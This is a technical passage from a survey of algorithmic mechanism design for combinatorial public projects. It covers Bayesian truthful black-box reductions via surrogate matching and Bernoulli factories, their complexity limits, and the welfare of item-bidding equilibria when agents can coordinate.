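The table shows the best ratios for polynomial-time maximal-in-range mechanisms, leaving out factors of m^ε and assuming that NP is not contained in P/poly.

| Agents | Without queries | With k-demand queries |
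|---|---|---|
| One with a coverage valuation | √m | 1 |
| Two with coverage valuations | √m | √m |
| Two with capped values | √m | open in 2011 |
| Three with capped values | √m | √m |
| Three with several needs | √m | √m |

For two agents with capped values, the earlier proof no longer works. In that proof, agent 2's cap was too high to matter, so agent 2's value for a set was the sum of its values for the separate resources. The planner can therefore offer agent 1 a subsidy for each resource equal to agent 2's value for it. Agent 1's favourite set then maximises social welfare, the sum of both agents' values.

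The model requires agents to answer the queries. For coverage valuations, answering them can require solving an NP-hard problem, so the model is better suited to agents who already know what they want than to agents who can only approximate it.

### Honest on average over the other agents

Planners can also relax the demand that honesty be best whatever the others report. Suppose each agent's valuation is drawn independently from a distribution known to everyone. A mechanism is Bayesian truthful if honesty maximises each agent's expected utility when the other agents' valuations follow these distributions and they report honestly. Truthfulness in expectation is stricter because it averages only over the mechanism's own coin tosses.

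Hartline and Lucier (2009), in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, showed that this relaxation removes the gap for agents who have a single private value for being served. Payments can make an algorithm Bayesian truthful exactly when each agent's chance of being served, averaged over the others' values, never falls as its own value rises. Approximation algorithms often violate this condition, but the planner can modify them to satisfy it.

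For example, suppose an agent's value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the algorithm serves it with probability 20%, 80% or 40% respectively. Whenever the agent reports 2 or 3, the planner tosses a coin to decide which of the two to pass to the algorithm. The agent is then served with probability 60% for either report, so its chance no longer falls when its report rises from 2 to 3. Its average benefit rises from 1 to about 1.07, because some of the service moves from the lower value to the higher one. The other agents are unaffected, since the algorithm still receives 2 and 3 equally often. The planner can therefore repair the algorithm for each agent separately.

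In practice, the planner must estimate these chances by running the algorithm on random samples. Hartline and Lucier's method keeps the resulting welfare loss below any chosen ε and runs in time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of agents.

### Matching a report to resampled valuations

Agents in a public project assign a value to every set, so the planner has no single scale along which to average. Bei and Huang (2010), in *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments*, handled agents with a small, finite number of possible valuations, but their mechanism is only approximately Bayesian truthful. Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian developed a similar reduction based on matching, which Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues (2017), in *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, later made exact. In its simplest form, the planner does the following for each agent:

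1. Draw several valuations, called surrogates, from the agent's distribution.
2. Draw further valuations, called replicas, and insert the agent's report among them at random, so that there are as many replicas as surrogates.
3. For each replica and surrogate, find the value that the replica would place, on average, on the algorithm's outcome if the algorithm received the surrogate.
4. Match replicas to surrogates so that the total value is as high as possible.
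5. Give the algorithm the surrogate matched to the agent's report, instead of the report itself.

The replicas in effect compete for the surrogates. The planner can easily find the best matching, even if the original problem is NP-hard, and charge the agent for the loss it causes the other replicas. Honesty is then optimal for the same reason as under VCG.

Every surrogate gets one replica, and the agent's report has the same distribution as the other replicas. The algorithm therefore receives valuations with their original distribution, and the repair for one agent does not affect the others. If the planner draws enough samples, most replicas resemble some surrogate, so the best matching achieves nearly as much welfare as the original algorithm.

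The two valuations used to show that the greedy algorithm is untruthful also illustrate the repair. Suppose they are equally likely, and the planner happens to have one replica and one surrogate with each valuation.

| Valuation | Value of {a, b} | Value of {b, c} | Greedy's choice | Set after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten villages in each district | 50 | 60 | {a, b} | {b, c} |
| One village in each district, a covers nothing | 3 | 6 | {b, c} | {a, b} |

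Keeping the greedy algorithm's choices gives a total value of 50 + 6 = 56, while exchanging them gives 60 + 3 = 63, so the planner exchanges them. An agent with the first valuation pays 3, the value the other replica loses in the exchange, and an agent with the second pays nothing. Neither could gain by reporting the other's valuation.

The exchange raises average welfare, but an agent with the second valuation now gets only half of the best possible value, whereas greedy always achieves at least 75% when k = 2. Bayesian reductions thus preserve an algorithm's average performance but not its worst-case ratio, as Hartline and Lucier also note about their own method.

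### Removing the sampling error

In step 3, the planner usually has to estimate the average values by sampling, and even small errors can let an agent gain by lying. Dughmi and colleagues give an example with two urns. Urn A always holds a prize worth 2 to the agent. Urn B holds a prize worth 1 slightly more than half the time, and one worth 3 otherwise. The agent slightly prefers A, but a planner who estimates the averages from samples will sometimes choose B by mistake. If the agent claims that the prize worth 3 is worthless, the planner always chooses A.

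Dughmi and colleagues instead choose an urn at random. Each urn's probability is proportional to e^(λv), where v is its average value on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ is a large constant. These probabilities exactly maximise the expected value plus a fixed bonus for randomness. The rule is therefore like an affine maximiser over lotteries, and suitable payments make it truthful. A larger λ reduces the loss of welfare.

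The planner can follow this rule without knowing v. It picks an urn at random, draws a number K from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and then draws K prizes from the urn with replacement. For each prize, it tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the prize's value. It selects the urn if all K coins land heads and otherwise starts again. All the coins land heads with probability e^(λ(v−1)), so the urns are selected with exactly the relative probabilities the rule requires. Dughmi and colleagues add a step that prevents long waits when all the values are low, then extend the method to matching by putting prices on the surrogates.

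The resulting mechanism is exactly Bayesian truthful and loses at most ε of each agent's expected value. The planner needs only samples from the distributions. But the mechanism relies on agents who are risk-neutral, have independent valuations and expect one another to be honest.

### How far Bayesian reductions reach

The running time depends on how varied the possible valuations are. The known bound on the number of surrogates grows exponentially with the dimension of the valuations, roughly the number of independent numbers needed to describe one. By this bound, keeping the matching's loss below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes about 10^14 surrogates for dimension 10.

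If each agent in a public project has one of a small number of known submodular valuations, the planner can apply the reduction to the greedy algorithm and get close to 63% of the best possible welfare on average. General coverage valuations over many resources are far more varied, so the reduction does not give a fast mechanism for them.

Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos (2019), in *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors*, prove that some dependence on this variety is unavoidable. They consider a single buyer of m goods whose value for a bundle is the sum of independent values for the goods in it. The distribution of these values has a short description, but the number of possible valuations is exponential in m. The reduction isn't given the set of bundles the seller can supply and can get information about it only by running the algorithm. For some algorithms, every polynomial-time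 Bayesian truthful reduction loses a factor of order m^(1/4) in expected welfare.

This limit applies to general-purpose reductions, not to every mechanism for the problem. A planner who knows the constraints may do much better. In a public project with one such agent, the best set is the k most valuable resources.

*On the Impossibility of Black-Box Transformations in Mechanism Design* (Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier, 2011) shows why the reductions need both the average-case standard and the welfare objective. Even when each agent has a single private value, no general polynomial-time reduction can make a mechanism truthful in expectation while approximately preserving worst-case welfare ratios. For makespan, the time when the last job in a schedule finishes, no such reduction exists even if the mechanism only has to be Bayesian truthful and perform well on average.

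Their results leave open whether a reduction to ordinary truthfulness could preserve average welfare for agents with a single value. Gergatsouli and colleagues conjecture that it cannot, and prove this for reductions that optimise over lotteries as maximal-in-distributional-range mechanisms do.

### Good equilibria without honest bids

A planner can also stop requiring honest reports and require only that the outcome be good once agents have settled on their strategies. *Item Bidding for Combinatorial Public Projects* (Markakis and Telelis, 2014) analyses a mechanism in which each agent bids separately on every resource. The planner selects the k resources with the highest total bids and charges VCG payments, computed as if each agent's value for a set were the sum of its bids on the resources in that set. This takes little computation, but agents generally can't express their real valuations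 through separate bids.

For XOS agents, who value a set at its highest total on any of several price lists, Markakis and Telelis prove that some equilibrium achieves the best possible welfare. Other equilibria can have much lower welfare. Suppose 100 agents must choose one of two resources. Agent 1 values either resource at 1, while the other 99 agents value only the first, also at 1. If agent 1 bids 1 on the second resource and everyone else bids nothing, the planner chooses the second, for a welfare of 1 instead of 100.

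None of the 99 agents can gain by acting alone. An agent who bids 1 on the first resource only creates a tie, and if the tie-break favours that resource, the agent pays 1 for something worth 1. But if two of these agents each bid 1, the first resource wins and neither pays anything, because the other's bid alone would have matched agent 1's.

How bad an equilibrium can be therefore depends on how many agents can coordinate. Markakis and Telelis consider equilibria in which no group of up to ℓ agents can change its bids so that every member gains. They assume agents never bid more in total for a set than it is worth to them. For n XOS agents, the best possible welfare is at most 1 + n/ℓ times the equilibrium welfare, with n/ℓ rounded up, and in some cases it is max(2, n/ℓ) times as high. The table gives both figures for 100 agents.

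| Largest group that can coordinate | Loss factor in a known bad case | Upper bound on the loss factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |

To prove the upper bound, Markakis and Telelis consider what would happen if a group bid its members' true values for the resources in the best set. At least one member of any such group would not gain, so they can remove the members one at a time and add up the inequalities. This shows that the equilibrium's total welfare plus the group's own value in equilibrium is at least the group's value for the best set. They then divide all the agents into groups of at most ℓ and add these bounds to get the ratio.

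If each agent needs only one resource, the loss is at most a factor of 2 + n/(kℓ). For 100 agents who choose ten resources and cannot coordinate, this bound is 12 instead of 101.

Coordination can also upset a good outcome. Suppose three agents each value the first of two resources at 1. Agents 2 and 3 value the second at 1.1, and agent 1 values it at 0. The first resource has the higher welfare, 3 against 2.2, but if agents 2 and 3 each bid 1.1 on the second, they get it without paying. Strong equilibria, which no group of any size can upset, may not exist for all valuations. Markakis and Telelis prove that they exist for agents who value all the resources they want equally, up to a cap.

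Auctions need less coordination, because a bidder who wants an item can outbid the others without help. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), separate first-price auctions held at the same time guarantee at least 63% of the best welfare in equilibrium for XOS bidders. The guarantee also holds for bidders who bid by no-regret learning, which in the long run does at least as well on average as any fixed bid.

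Agents still have to find their best bids under equilibrium guarantees, so the computational difficulty remains. In the item-bidding mechanism, for instance, even a lone agent with a coverage valuation has to find its best set.
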